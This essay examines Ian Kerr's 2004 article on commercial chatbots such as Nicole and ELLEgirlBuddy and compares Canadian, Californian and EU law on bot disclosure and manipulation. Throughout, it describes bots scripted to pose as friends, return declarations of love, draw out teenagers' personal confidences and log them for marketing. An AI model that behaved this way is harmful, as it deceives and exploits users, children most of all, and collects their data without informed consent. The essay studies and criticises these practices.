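# Ian Kerr's "Bots, Babes and the Californication of Commerce" (2004) on deceptive software agents

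## Which bots did Kerr write about, and how could they mislead people?

*Bots, Babes and the Californication of Commerce* is a 2004 article by the Canadian law professor Ian Kerr about software that talks to customers on a company's behalf. A bot is a program that carries on a conversation or performs tasks online without a person operating it. In the few years before Kerr wrote, companies had begun to put bots on their websites and on instant-messaging services. Some had a name and a face, and a few had a family, hobbies and a favourite colour. Kerr argued that people could come to trust such a bot much as they trust a friend, and that the company behind it could use that trust to influence what they bought and to collect the information they shared with the bot.

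Kerr (1965–2019) held the Canada Research Chair in Ethics, Law and Technology at the University of Ottawa. He writes in *Biography* that he completed a doctorate in philosophy and then took a joint appointment in philosophy, law and information technology. His early work on software agents concerned contracts, including a 1999 article on how legislatures should treat agreements that programs negotiate and enter into without human review. In the 2004 article, he turned to how software could influence the people making deals.

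Kerr's summary of the article, on the *Journal Articles* page of his website, describes bots that simulate familiarity and "create the illusion of friendship", sometimes to misdirect consumers. It also describes covert surveillance during automated selling. Kerr calls the article his first scholarly contribution to On the Identity Trail, the research project on anonymity and privacy that he led. The title borrows from the Red Hot Chili Peppers song "Californication", and Kate Darling notes in her review for *Ian Kerr*, Jotwell's memorial collection of short reviews, that Kerr also began and ended the article with the band's lyrics. She writes that other forward-looking scholars of the time were studying bots as go-betweens in contracts, and that few of them foresaw social manipulation.

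Kerr reused much of the material in *Virtual Playgrounds and Buddybots* (2005), an article about marketing to children aged nine to 14 that he wrote with the criminologist Valerie Steeves. Steeves and Kerr acknowledge that many elements of their section on bots come from the 2004 article. The section includes both of his main examples, a customer-service bot called Nicole and a magazine's bot called ELLEgirlBuddy, along with the company statements on which he based his suspicions.

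### Why a bot need not pass for human

Kerr traced the design of these bots back to the beginnings of artificial intelligence. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed what people now call the Turing test. An interrogator types questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if it fools the interrogator. The commercial bots of the period were far from passing. Hugh Loebner, who had offered $100,000 for the first program to pass an unrestricted version of the test, told the trade journalist Beth Cox in 2001 that the contestants had not "even come close".

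A sales bot can be effective without passing as human. On this point, Kerr drew on research in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use and respond to machines. A later article on privacy, *People Can Be So Fake*, summarizes a large literature in communications and psychology showing that people tend to react to technology that imitates a person as though somebody were there. Heckman and Wobbrock had already applied Stanford research to commerce in *Put Your Best Face Forward*, warning that consumers "may unwittingly treat agents as competent, trustworthy, living counterparts". Even people who know they are dealing with a program can be polite to it or feel a little pushed around by it.

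Affective computing, the design of systems that detect, imitate or respond to human emotion, gave developers more ways to do this. In his summary of another 2005 article, co-written with Marcus Bornfreund, Kerr describes developers using cognitive science and artificial intelligence to build avatars (on-screen characters) that could gain consumers' trust.

### Nicole

Nicole was a virtual representative, or vRep. The San Francisco company NativeMinds used this trade name for its bots that answered customers' questions on a firm's behalf. It sold vReps to large companies, including Dove, which had "Katie" for skincare advice, Coca-Cola, which had "Hank" for job enquiries, and the pet-food brand Iams, which had "Anne". NativeMinds used Nicole on its own website to demonstrate and advertise the product.

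Steeves and Kerr reprint a conversation that Kerr had with Nicole, with his thoughts in italics between the lines. The bot introduced itself as a virtual representative (vRep) and asked for his name. To test the program, Kerr asked a deliberately vague question, whether vReps were legal. Nicole invited him to ask something more specific or to email the company about anything that might involve its legal department. Kerr joked that the bot evaded questions as skillfully as his very best law students. When he asked a precise question about licensing, Nicole answered that NativeMinds generally charged by the number of conversations a vRep could hold at once.

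By now Kerr suspected that the program was only responding to keywords, so he told Nicole it was totally cool. The scripted reply expressed pleasure at his approval and steered him back to the company's products. When he typed that he had no more questions, the reply was "Come on, you have got to have more questions." Kerr records that this annoyed him even though he knew Nicole was a program, which supports the point about unwitting reactions.

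Nicole's later replies matter more to the argument than the banter does. When Kerr asked whether the program remembered his earlier question, it quoted his words about licensing, so it had evidently stored them. He then asked how vReps think so fast. The candid answer was that the program compares a user's question with possible answers and selects the most suitable one. But when he objected that this was not really thinking, the next reply began with what "another user" had told Nicole about neurons. NativeMinds' writers had given a pattern-matching program something like an acquaintance and a memory of their chat. Kerr thought the programmers were clever, but that the reply left out moral thinking by reducing thought to firing neurons or circuits. He thought entrepreneurs building such machines would need to understand moral thinking better.

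Cox (2001), in *A Chat with a Virtual Customer Service Rep*, had much the same experience three years before Kerr published. The bot, Nicole, asked for her name. When Cox typed "Why?", the only reason it gave was to make the conversation "more pleasant", and it asked again. She gave her name, though she did not much like the tone. Later she asked a question the program could not handle, and it told her it was logging the question to a file. Jody Ferrara, a NativeMinds employee, told Cox that the company designed vReps to be "almost human" without trying to fool anyone into thinking they were real people. Nicole fits that description, since its persona was thin, it said it was virtual in its opening lines, and most of its replies were about the product. The chat is weak evidence of deception, but rather good evidence that a few scripted pleasantries can get a name out of a reluctant stranger.

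Despite the word "Babes" in the title, gender plays no part in Kerr's summary of the article or in the argument as Darling describes it. Cox thought Nicole looked a little like the actress Diana Rigg, and Darling calls Kerr's exchange with the bot a "flirtation", but Steeves and Kerr do not ask why Nicole and ELLEgirlBuddy were both female.

### ELLEgirlBuddy

The second bot, ELLEgirlBuddy, had a much fuller character. It was a buddy bot, a program on an instant-messaging service that presents itself as a friend while marketing for a company. ActiveBuddy built it for the teen magazine ELLEgirl, whose website launched it on 19 February 2002. Users added it to their contact list alongside their actual friends and typed to it in the same small window.

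Steeves and Kerr describe ELLEgirlBuddy's persona as a red-haired sixteen-year-old who lived in San Francisco with her parents and older brother. She liked kickboxing and French class, watched *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*, and hoped to design handbags and work abroad as a foreign correspondent. She also wrote about problems with her body image. Her messages used a teenager's lower-case shorthand. In one that Steeves and Kerr quote from the *Los Angeles Times*, she mentions making clothes out of Gap T-shirts, a crush on a kickboxing instructor and a taste for reading with a mocha, then ends with "u?", inviting the girl at the other end to reply. The script occasionally included a recommendation to read ELLEgirl.

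Timothy Kay, Robert Hoffer and Peter Levitan started ActiveBuddy in January 2000 to let people look up stock quotes, sports scores and the weather by typing ordinary sentences, according to *SmarterChild*, Hsu's (2025) history for the Computer History Museum. Its demonstration bot, SmarterChild, searched each message for keywords, stored details such as the user's name, and replied with lines written by a team that included schoolteachers and a rock musician. But the company then discovered that 97 per cent of users, many of them teenagers, were chatting for fun, which it classed as "inane chat".

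One way to make money from it was brand marketing, and bots for a Radiohead album, an Austin Powers film, eBay and Ford followed. Companies paid by the seat for bots they used internally and by the session for marketing bots, according to *Virtual Elves*, a Dr. Dobb's article for software developers. The session fee gave ActiveBuddy a direct interest in people coming back to talk. ActiveBuddy also sold sponsorship inside SmarterChild. The biscuit maker Keebler tried a one-line notice about a sweepstakes there, and 6.5 per cent of those who saw it clicked, though the rate fell to 3 per cent in the wider rollout. The results persuaded Keebler to commission "Becky", a recipe bot with a suburban Chicago background that often mentioned Vanilla Wafers.

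ELLEgirl's publisher was delighted with its bot and attributed the success to the bot's personality. In *IM Marketing Picks up Steam* (2002), a trade report, Judy Koutsky of the publisher's online arm credited the bot with an 83 per cent rise in the site's traffic between January and February, and said that more than half the girls who visited it returned. ClickZ's *IM*, a marketing column that repeats figures from a trade case study, reports over 50 million messages to the bot and click-through rates of 10 to 13 per cent for advertisers. These figures come from people with something to sell, and they include no comparison with, for example, a plain search tool on the same service without the sixteen-year-old persona. They therefore don't separate the effect of the persona from the novelty of having a bot in the contact list. They do show that many people talked to the bot and that the client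 believed it had paid for friendship.

### How trust becomes data

ActiveBuddy's chief executive, Steve Klein, presented the bots as the opposite of spam, a "fully opt-in, pull model" in which nobody received a message without asking for one. Steeves and Kerr accept that the conversations were engaging and that users began them, but they object to what happened during them.

A bot begins to mislead people through its persona, which invites trust. In an interview that Steeves and Kerr quote, Klein said the goal was for the agents to become "actual friends of the people that interact with them". A bot's product recommendation would then carry as much weight as one person's advice to another to buy a Volvo. Trust also leads people to confide, and ELLEgirlBuddy's script encouraged this by first offering stories about its family and its body. The girl typing to it could answer in kind, as she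 would with a friend at school.

ActiveBuddy kept users' answers in logs. According to the same interview, these let its agents gather and retrieve information about people so as to "understand a user's emotions, schedules, and so on". The company could draw on the logs in later conversations, which made the bot seem more attentive and more like somebody who knew the user. Steeves and Kerr warn of a cycle that "could turn vicious", in which people would confide more as the bots got better at imitating friendship, and the bots would use what people confided to improve the imitation. They expected advertisers to be the first to profit and feared more sinister kinds of surveillance later on.

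There is good evidence that the early steps of this cycle were already happening. SmarterChild's logs held millions of messages reading "I love you", which the writer in Dr. Dobb's attributed to children "or lonely adults", and Klein had described the record-keeping as a feature. Evidence that the logs led to better imitation is harder to find in the technology of 2002. Staff wrote every line that these bots produced, so a bot could recall a stored name or preference but could not learn from its conversations how to be more charming. The writers had to make any improvements, and to some extent they did. Chris Bray, an ActiveBuddy vice president, told the public radio station WNYC that the company found its young users liked to chat and so expanded the replies to keep a conversation going "instead of just dead-ending it". This was a slow, manual form of the cycle Kerr described. Steeves and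 Kerr presented the vicious version as a forecast.

The research in *People Can Be So Fake* also complicates the first step. It includes a well-documented finding that humanlike interfaces make people feel observed and evaluated, which might lead them to say less. Kerr's argument holds only if the persona's warmth outweighs that effect, at least for lonely or young users. A bot with the persona of a chatty sixteen-year-old who admits to her own worries could plausibly overcome it where a formal on-screen assistant would not, but none of the companies' figures tests this.

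### Three things a user might wrongly believe

Bray denied that the agents were deceptive. Brooke Gladstone, who interviewed him for WNYC, asked whether it was disingenuous to have a machine pose as a friend to sell things to young people. "We don't purport to be anything other than a machine," he answered, adding that each agent explains what it is when a user first says hello. He said the agents were meant to deliver information and services, not to be an online friend. Gladstone pointed out that ELLEgirlBuddy told lonely teenagers it loved them if they typed it first. Bray saw no harm in that, saying that it was a game and that there was not enough love in the world anyway.

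This is hard to reconcile with Klein's hope for "actual friends", or with Koutsky, the paying client, who said of the girls using the bot that "they are also talking to a friend". Part of the conflict disappears once we separate three beliefs a user might hold: that the bot is human, that it is a friend, and that the conversation is private. She could be wrong about any one of these and right about the others.

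Bray has a fair case that the bots did not fool people into thinking they were human. When Gladstone asked SmarterChild whether it was alive, it replied that it was a robot and then tried to sell her a T-shirt. Nicole also said it was virtual. ELLEgirlBuddy fits the case less well, because its script gave the explanation that Bray describes, then a biography that could only be true of a person. Even so, the millions of declarations of love sent to bots do not show that the senders were fooled. Bray recalled users who knew they were dealing with a program and swore at it until its script demanded an apology, then amused themselves by trying to trick it into accepting a false one.

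People can still think of a bot as a friend after being told it is a machine. We trust a friend's recommendation because the friend has tried the product, wishes us well, or at least has no sponsor. ELLEgirlBuddy had never worn a Gap T-shirt, and it existed to send girls to a magazine. A teenager could know she was typing to a program and still trust its suggestions as she would a friend's, which was Klein's stated ambition for the product. Steeves and Kerr go further and write that the logging served to "trick children and other consumers" into thinking they were chatting with actual friends. They have no survey of users to support so strong a claim about what people believed. The best evidence in the article is Klein's description, as chief executive, of what the company was trying to achieve.

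Kerr's case is strongest on users' belief that their chats were private, because neither the bot's persona nor an announcement that it is a machine would correct that belief. An instant message looks like a private exchange between two parties, and a user who knows that one of them is software may feel safer, since no person seems to be listening. Steeves and Kerr think most users had no idea that a company was building large personal profiles from their chats and using them to shape what the bot said next. ActiveBuddy's privacy policy explained the data collection with the phrase "in order to enhance your experience". Few people would have learned much from that even if they had read it, and a 2003 survey by Joseph Turow, which Steeves and Kerr cite, suggests that many were reassured simply because a policy existed, since 57 per cent of adults wrongly believed that a site with a privacy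 policy would not share their information with other organisations.

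## What did Kerr think the law had missed, and what did he propose?

By 2004 most Canadian provinces had passed electronic commerce statutes, which dealt with software agents mainly by making their deals binding. The statutes followed the Uniform Electronic Commerce Act, a model law that the Uniform Law Conference of Canada drafted in 1999 for the provinces to enact. Under the Act, a program that can act in a transaction without human review is an electronic agent, and it can form a contract with a person or another electronic agent. Steeves and Kerr list British Columbia, Ontario, Nova Scotia, Prince Edward Island and Saskatchewan among the provinces that adopted this rule.

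The Uniform Act partly protects people who deal with programs. Someone who makes a material mistake, such as ordering ten items instead of one, can usually get out of the deal if the program offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. But the Act has no rule for a customer who makes no such mistake but acts because a program has won her trust. Steeves and Kerr write that this use of bots had gone "practically unnoticed", and that electronic commerce legislation did not address the legal problems it could cause.

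### How a program can bind its user

Kerr had worked on the earlier problem himself, under a commission from the Uniform Law Conference. *Spirits in a Material World* (Kerr, 1999), which grew out of that work, examined how a program can commit its user to a contract the user has never seen. A vending machine poses little difficulty, because its owner has offered goods at a fixed price and the customer accepts by putting in coins. Kerr was interested in programs that could settle the terms themselves. At the MIT Media Lab, an experimental marketplace called Kasbah already let people create buying and selling agents, give them price limits and leave them to bargain.

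Traditional contract law posed three obstacles to contracts made by programs. A program is not a legal person, lacks the mental capacity needed to make a contract, and cannot take part in a meeting of the minds. Courts had long softened the last requirement. Since *Smith v. Hughes* (1871), a person who behaves as though they agree must keep the bargain, whatever they privately intended. Kerr thought this reasoning worked when a program merely passed on its user's offer, but not when it made an offer the user had not predicted, because the user had then done nothing that looked like agreeing.

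Kerr rejected some academics' proposal to solve the problem by declaring programs to be legal persons. The uniform acts treated a program's operations as an extension of the person or company using it. Kerr preferred to build on the law of agency, which governs when one person (the agent) can make a contract for another (the principal). A principal must honour deals that the agent makes within the authority the principal has given, or appears to have given, and can choose to adopt a deal that went further. Comparing programs to agents is attractive partly because the common law lets a minor act as an agent, so an agent need not have full capacity to make its own contracts. The analogy is imperfect because a minor, unlike a program, is a person.

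Kerr's 1999 article discussed deceit in about a paragraph. He warned that programmers would learn to design "deceitful and perhaps even malicious" agents, doubted a suggestion that "regulator agents" could police online markets, and moved on to software that malfunctions. In a footnote, he also worried that wealthy companies' programs would take advantage of older and weaker ones. Contract law lets minors out of bargains partly to protect them from exploitation, and he wondered whether it might have to protect users of inferior software too. In the 2004 article, the weaker party was a human customer. Agency law can make a company responsible for what its bot does, but this is of limited help to her because a court would still need a rule for which ways of persuading a customer are wrong.

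### Three legal wrongs that might not fit

According to Darling's Jotwell review, Kerr argued that companies could exploit people's friendship-like trust in bots in ways that went beyond contemporary legal thinking on misrepresentation, undue influence and breach of privacy. Darling doesn't explain how he reached this conclusion, but the bots he studied suggest his likely reasoning.

Misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that leads someone into a contract. ELLEgirlBuddy's script was full of false statements, including some about kickboxing and French class, but a girl who knew she was typing to a program could hardly claim to have relied on them. A recommendation to read a magazine doesn't fit the definition because it is an opinion, and neither does a friendly tone, because it isn't a statement.

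Undue influence occurs when one person uses a position of trust or power to obtain a bargain that the other did not freely choose. Courts developed the doctrine for relationships such as solicitor and client, and the usual remedy is to undo the transaction. That remedy would do little for a reader who chats with a magazine's bot and buys the magazine from a shop a week later at the normal price.

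Breach of privacy here means collecting, using or disclosing personal information without the person's knowledge and consent. This definition is hard to apply when the user typed the information in herself. Darling puts "consensually" in quotation marks when she describes how companies could persuade people to reveal their data, and most of the dispute between Kerr and the industry is about whether such disclosures are really consensual.

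Kerr may have underrated existing law. Canada's Competition Act prohibited materially misleading representations in the promotion of a product, and it required courts to consider the general impression as well as the literal meaning. A regulator could have argued that the persona of a sixteen-year-old friend gave a general impression of disinterested advice. Kerr had also considered a more demanding standard in a 2001 article, where he asked whether internet providers might owe fiduciary duties, the strict duties of loyalty that a trustee owes, to users who depended on them. The same question could be asked about a company that wanted its bots to become people's friends, but neither Kerr's summary of the 2004 article nor Darling's review mentions it.

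### ELLEgirlBuddy under the Canadian Code

The most detailed legal analysis of the bots is in Steeves and Kerr (2005). They acknowledge the 2004 article for their section on the bots but not for the one on the law, so the legal analysis should be credited to the 2005 article. They measured ELLEgirlBuddy against the *Canadian Code of Practice for Consumer Protection in Electronic Commerce* (2004), a voluntary set of standards for online sellers. The Working Group on Electronic Commerce and Consumers, whose members came from different sectors of the economy, began work on the Code in 1999, and federal, provincial and territorial ministers endorsed it on 16 January 2004. Its preface describes it as a set of benchmarks for good practice that leave existing legal rights and remedies unchanged, so a seller could ignore the Code without necessarily breaking any law.

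Principle 1.1 requires sellers to give consumers enough truthful information, in plain language, to decide whether and how to complete a transaction. Principle 1.2 prohibits deceptive or misleading marketing. Steeves and Kerr argue that many people who deal with such bots will not fully appreciate the nature of the transaction, and that the marketing is arguably misleading and "perhaps even deceptive". The rule on misleading marketing fits ELLEgirlBuddy fairly well, because the bot was an advertisement with the persona of a friend. The rule on information fits only if chatting counts as a transaction, in which the user gives facts about herself in exchange for entertainment. This describes ActiveBuddy's business reasonably well, but the drafters of a code for online shops probably did not have it in mind.

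Under principle 3.1, sellers should take reasonable steps to ensure that a consumer's agreement to a contract is "fully informed and intentional". This principle and the electronic agent provisions in the provincial statutes have the least to do with ELLEgirlBuddy, which recommended things but did not sell them. Kerr also had purchases in mind, since Darling mentions that the 2004 article used the example of buying a Palm Tungsten T2, a handheld organiser, online. Principle 3.1 would be the most important rule in the Code for a bot that talks a customer through a sale and then completes it.

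The privacy rules raise a much more serious problem for ActiveBuddy. Principle 4.1 requires sellers to follow the fair information principles in the Code's appendix. An organisation must identify its purposes before or when it collects personal information, and it needs the person's knowledge and consent. It may collect only what those purposes require, and it needs fresh consent to use the information for anything else, unless the law requires that use.

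ActiveBuddy's stated purpose was "to enhance your experience", which Steeves and Kerr call "disingenuous at best". The phrase has some truth to it, since a bot that remembers a user's name may well be more fun to talk to. But it fails as a statement of purpose because it describes a benefit to the user and leaves out what the company will do with her words. Almost any use would fit it. That also makes the limits on collection and use ineffective, because a company measures both against its announced purpose. If the purpose is a better experience, it is arguably necessary to log every message and to consult the log to make a product recommendation more persuasive. The company could have put in its policy the more informative description of the logs that Klein had given in his interview.

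The claim that the law had missed something is also weakest on privacy. The Code took its fair information principles from a 1996 national standard, and Parliament had written the same standard into the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), Canada's privacy statute for the private sector. A company covered by PIPEDA had to state its purposes and obtain consent whether or not it had signed up to the Code. A Canadian complaint against ActiveBuddy might still have raised questions of jurisdiction, because the company was American.

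Under principle 8.1, communications of particular interest to children must not exploit their "credulity, lack of experience or sense of loyalty". Steeves and Kerr think ELLEgirlBuddy might plausibly have done this by offering anecdotes about its family and body in exchange for the user's own. The Code defines a child as someone under 13, and ELLEgirl was a magazine for teenagers, but they argue that the bot certainly communicated with younger children and suggest in a footnote that it arguably targeted them. If so, principle 8.3 also required the seller to get a parent's express and verifiable consent before collecting a child's information. PIPEDA did not mention children, but Steeves and Kerr expected a Canadian court to hold that nobody under 18 could consent without a parent, which would mean that the bot's whole intended audience in Canada needed permission.

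The American statute, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, was more accommodating. It requires parental consent for children under 13, but regulators accepted a less rigorous form of consent when a company kept the information for internal purposes. Those purposes included marketing back to a child based on the child's own preferences, which is close to what a buddy bot does. Steeves and Kerr object that the law therefore treated watching children play in order to sell them things as "inherently benign".

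Compliance with the Code would have been hard to check in any case. In *Pilot project*, Lawson, St-Pierre and colleagues (2003) set out to determine how far online retailers applied the Code in their policies and practices. They examined only a sample of retailers' websites and stated policies for the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, a Canadian consumer group. The conduct that worried Steeves and Kerr was in ELLEgirlBuddy's conversations and logs, which a review of this kind would not cover.

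### Is opting in the same as consenting?

ActiveBuddy had a serious answer to these objections. A girl had to add the bot to her contact list, and it sent nothing until she typed to it. She decided what to tell it, and she could lie, change the subject or stop. The company had a privacy policy that users could read, and Klein said the last thing it wanted was to wreck instant messaging as spam had wrecked email. Teenagers also share personal details with advice columns, shop assistants and magazine quizzes, and most people would find it odd if the law treated this as not really their choice. Many of the girls who tried the bot came back, so they presumably liked it.

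Steeves and Kerr credit the bots' creators with recognising how much people disliked unwanted marketing. But they argue that a user who agrees to chat has not agreed to let a company keep the chat and use it to shape the next one. The user cannot give informed consent to logging she does not know about, or to a purpose nobody has told her. In his summary of the 2005 article he wrote with Bornfreund, Kerr puts the same conclusion more strongly, describing businesses that used bots to collect personal information and private communications "without lawful consent".

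The defence works well against a charge of spamming, because asking permission before making contact protects people from interruption, the main harm of spam. It does nothing about recording. Both bots were also scripted to ask questions, so users did not quite choose every topic, although Steeves and Kerr expected ActiveBuddy to argue that they did. Users could decline to answer, but the company's writers had a good deal of control over what they were asked.

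The reply also has a weak point. Steeves and Kerr assert that most consumers did not know the companies logged their conversations and would have refused if they had known. Turow's 2003 survey gives some indirect support to the claim that they did not know. Of the 47 per cent of adults who said privacy policies were easy to understand, two-thirds wrongly believed that a site with a policy would not share their data. The claim that they would have refused is a guess, and perhaps a poor one, because users could tell that a bot stored something when it greeted them by name on their return, and many kept chatting. The legal argument does not need this guess, because the fair information principles require knowledge as well as consent. A company that conceals its purpose is therefore in breach even if most of its customers would have agreed.

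A company that explained everything would be a harder case for both sides. Suppose ActiveBuddy had plainly told each girl that it kept her messages and used them to make its sponsors' suggestions more persuasive. If she carried on, her consent would be informed, and the objection about logging would largely disappear. Kerr's summary of the 2004 article suggests that he would still have been uneasy. He writes that some interactions between people and machines can "diminish consumers' ability to make informed choices", and a persona could do that even to someone who had all the facts. Nicole had annoyed Kerr even though he knew it was software. Better notices may do little to reduce the influence of a friendly character.

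Steeves and Kerr conclude that rules on consent and transparency had been "ineffective in protecting kids' online privacy", because children do not read long policies and a 12-year-old can get past an age check by going back and entering a different age. This is persuasive, but it weakens their complaint about ActiveBuddy's policy, because a girl who never opened the policy would have been no better informed if the company had written it honestly.

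In a 2006 article on PIPEDA, Kerr, Jennifer Barrigar and Jacquelyn Burkell argued that privacy law treats consent as something a person goes on giving and can generally withdraw at any time, whereas in contract law a person consents once, at the moment of agreement. They also examined the psychological barriers that stop people from withdrawing consent. They were writing about data protection in general, but the argument applies to buddy bots. If a user added ELLEgirlBuddy to her contact list in February, that would not settle whether she still consented in June, after months of friendly conversation had given her a reason to stay.

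### What he asked for

Although its argument was broad, the 2004 article made modest proposals. According to Darling's review for Jotwell, Kerr called on policymakers to re-evaluate their consumer-protection principles and to study automated manipulation in electronic commerce. Kerr's own summary contains no proposal. Neither account mentions a duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine, a ban on logging conversations, or a right to cancel a purchase that a bot encouraged.

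The 2005 articles go a little further. In his summary of the article he wrote with Bornfreund, Kerr says they offered "some basic consumer protection principles" as an antidote to the bots, but he does not list them there. Steeves and Kerr say the rules of the Canadian Code are worth keeping in mind when deciding whether to clarify the law. They call the marketing "arguably" misleading, but say that ActiveBuddy and many similar businesses "clearly" did not respect several of the fair information requirements. Whether or not there were violations, they see a clear need for further study, especially where children are concerned.

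Kerr's caution in calling for study made some sense, since a detailed rule written for the scripted bots of 2002 might not have lasted long. But a call for study doesn't give companies a rule to follow or tell misled customers where to complain. Kerr had been more definite in 1999, when he proposed using an existing body of law to solve a problem about contracts.

Steeves and Kerr end by asking whether children need special rules in online playgrounds, and whether consumer protection should specifically cover avatars that take the place of people. They also ask whether the law should treat bots the same as people during contract negotiations. The electronic commerce statutes had settled this only in part, with their rules on validity and mistakes. Their most radical question is whether there are any human functions that "we ought to prohibit machines from carrying out". Befriending a child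 to sell her something is an obvious candidate, but Steeves and Kerr do not propose to ban it.

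## Do later laws on bot disclosure meet Kerr's concern?

California and the European Union now require some bots to disclose that they are machines. Disclosure corrects a user's belief that she is talking to a human, which was the least serious problem with Nicole and ELLEgirlBuddy. Most of these rules do little about bots that pose as friends or companies that keep the conversations and use them to sell things. California has gone further for children, in a statute whose main duties begin in July 2027.

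### California's 2018 bot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) took effect on 1 July 2019. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *I Am Robot*, called it the first regulation of its kind in the United States. A person breaks this law only if all of the following are true:

1. The person uses a bot to communicate with someone in California online. A bot here is an automated account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person".
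2. The person intends to mislead the other party about the bot's artificial identity.
3. The purpose of misleading them is to deceive them knowingly about the content of the communication.
4. The aim of the deception is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable if the disclosure is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot interacts with.

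The third condition greatly narrows the law. Suppose a shoe shop gives its bot a human name, hides that it is software, and has it describe the shoes accurately. The shop has arguably done nothing unlawful, because it has misled customers only about who is talking. A prosecutor would also have to prove what the shop intended. The statute sets no penalty and creates no right to sue, so enforcement depends on other laws, such as California's general law on unfair competition.

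ELLEgirlBuddy had an account on a messaging service and easily fits the definition of a bot. Nicole ran on NativeMinds' own website, so it is less obvious that there was an "account". Staff wrote every line both programs sent, so a defendant might argue that the posts were the result of a person, though the natural reading is that the program posted them. The definition does not depend on the technology used, so a keyword matcher from 2002 can meet it as well as a modern language model.

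Neither NativeMinds nor ActiveBuddy would have faced much risk under the law. Nicole introduced itself as a virtual representative, and NativeMinds said it was not trying to fool anyone. ActiveBuddy would rely on Bray's claim that each agent explained what it was when a user first said hello. A court might doubt that the explanation was "reasonably designed to inform" when it came with a biography of a sixteen-year-old girl. Even then, the prosecutor would have to prove that the company knowingly deceived users about content, and Klein's hope that users would take a bot's recommendation as they would a friend's does not clearly show that. The law also has no rule on logging.

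Two Assembly members proposed rewriting the statute in 2025, but their bill stopped in a Senate committee that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, regardless of intent, to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that came into force a few days earlier postponed other parts of the Act, but it deferred only certain obligations within Article 50, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). National authorities enforce the article, and the maximum fine for most companies is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

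The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they explain how the Commission reads the duty. They exclude simple automated replies, including "rule-based quick message answers", because these are not AI systems as the Act defines them. That may well exclude Nicole and ELLEgirlBuddy as originally built, since both picked from lines that staff had written. So the European rule, though broader than California's in most respects, might not cover the bots that worried Kerr. The rest of this comparison therefore assumes that both characters run on a present-day language model.

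The duty falls on the provider, which includes a company that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. ELLEgirlBuddy's provider would probably be the magazine's publisher, even though ActiveBuddy did the technical work. The duty doesn't apply where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. In *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, the Commission wants regulators to read this exception narrowly because it deprives people of transparency.

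Nicole's introduction might need a small edit. Under the draft guidelines of May 2026, a vague label such as "assistant" was insufficient, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*. "Virtual representative" is a little clearer, but many human assistants who work from home also call themselves virtual. NativeMinds could fix this by adding "I am an AI system" without changing any other line of the script.

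The European Commission would expect more of ELLEgirlBuddy, because it expects systems that may interact with children to give a notice they can easily understand. McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations* describes periodic reminders as sometimes necessary where users may form emotional attachments. In that case, the bot would again tell a girl who had been chatting for an hour about her body image that she was talking to a machine.

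The Commission's reasoning is close to Kerr's. Notice is supposed to help people "calibrate their trust" and avoid relying too heavily on a system's output. But the notice covers only what the system is. Under the guidelines, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, must also disclose whom they act for. This is the closest Article 50 comes to addressing hidden purposes, and it would help a customer haggling with a seller's program. ELLEgirlBuddy's users would have learned little from it, since the magazine's name was in the bot's name. They did not know what the company was doing with their messages, which in Europe is a matter for data protection law, much as it was for PIPEDA in Canada.

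The think tank interface made a similar complaint in its *Contribution to the consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations*, where it called disclosure necessary but not sufficient for trust. Article 5 of the AI Act comes closer to Kerr's worry. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. A company can comply with Article 50 and still violate this ban. The wording resembles Kerr's complaint about interactions that diminish consumers' ability to choose. However, the ban applies only if the technique causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, and buying a magazine is unlikely to qualify. A regulator would have a better case if the bot had exploited a girl's worries about her body.

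### California's companion chatbot laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) deals with relationships more directly. Since 1 January 2026, it has applied to companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. New York passed similar rules earlier in 2025, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) notes.

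The law doesn't cover Nicole, because it exempts bots used only for customer service. ELLEgirlBuddy fits the law's definition fairly well, since it had a personality and users who kept coming back to it. Its publisher might invoke another exemption, for bots used only for a business's operational purposes, but that would be hard to justify for a bot whose persona included a crush on a kickboxing instructor.

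SB 243 requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI regardless, and remind the user every three hours to take a break. The law also requires a protocol for dealing with suicidal users. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The statute doesn't stop an operator from presenting the chatbot as a user's friend, keeping her messages and using them to sell her things.

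Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stricter law for minors on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that it is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips. The law covers everyone under 18, so all of ELLEgirl's teenage readers would count as children, though not all of them did under the Canadian Code. Operators must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children.

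Several provisions in the text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), could almost have ELLEgirlBuddy in mind:

| What ELLEgirlBuddy or its maker did | The rule for child users from 1 July 2027 |
|---|---|
| Gave the bot a human biography and had it return declarations of love | Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot claiming to be human or capable of emotion, or simulating romantic interest |
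| Aimed to make agents "actual friends" of their users | The same duty covers claims to understand a child through a special or unique relationship, and encouraging her to rely on the chatbot for emotional support |
| Slipped recommendations for the magazine into the chat | Operators must clearly label advertising and may not target it using a child's personal information in a chat |
| Logged conversations and drew on them later | Memory of past conversations is off by default, and only a parent can turn it on |
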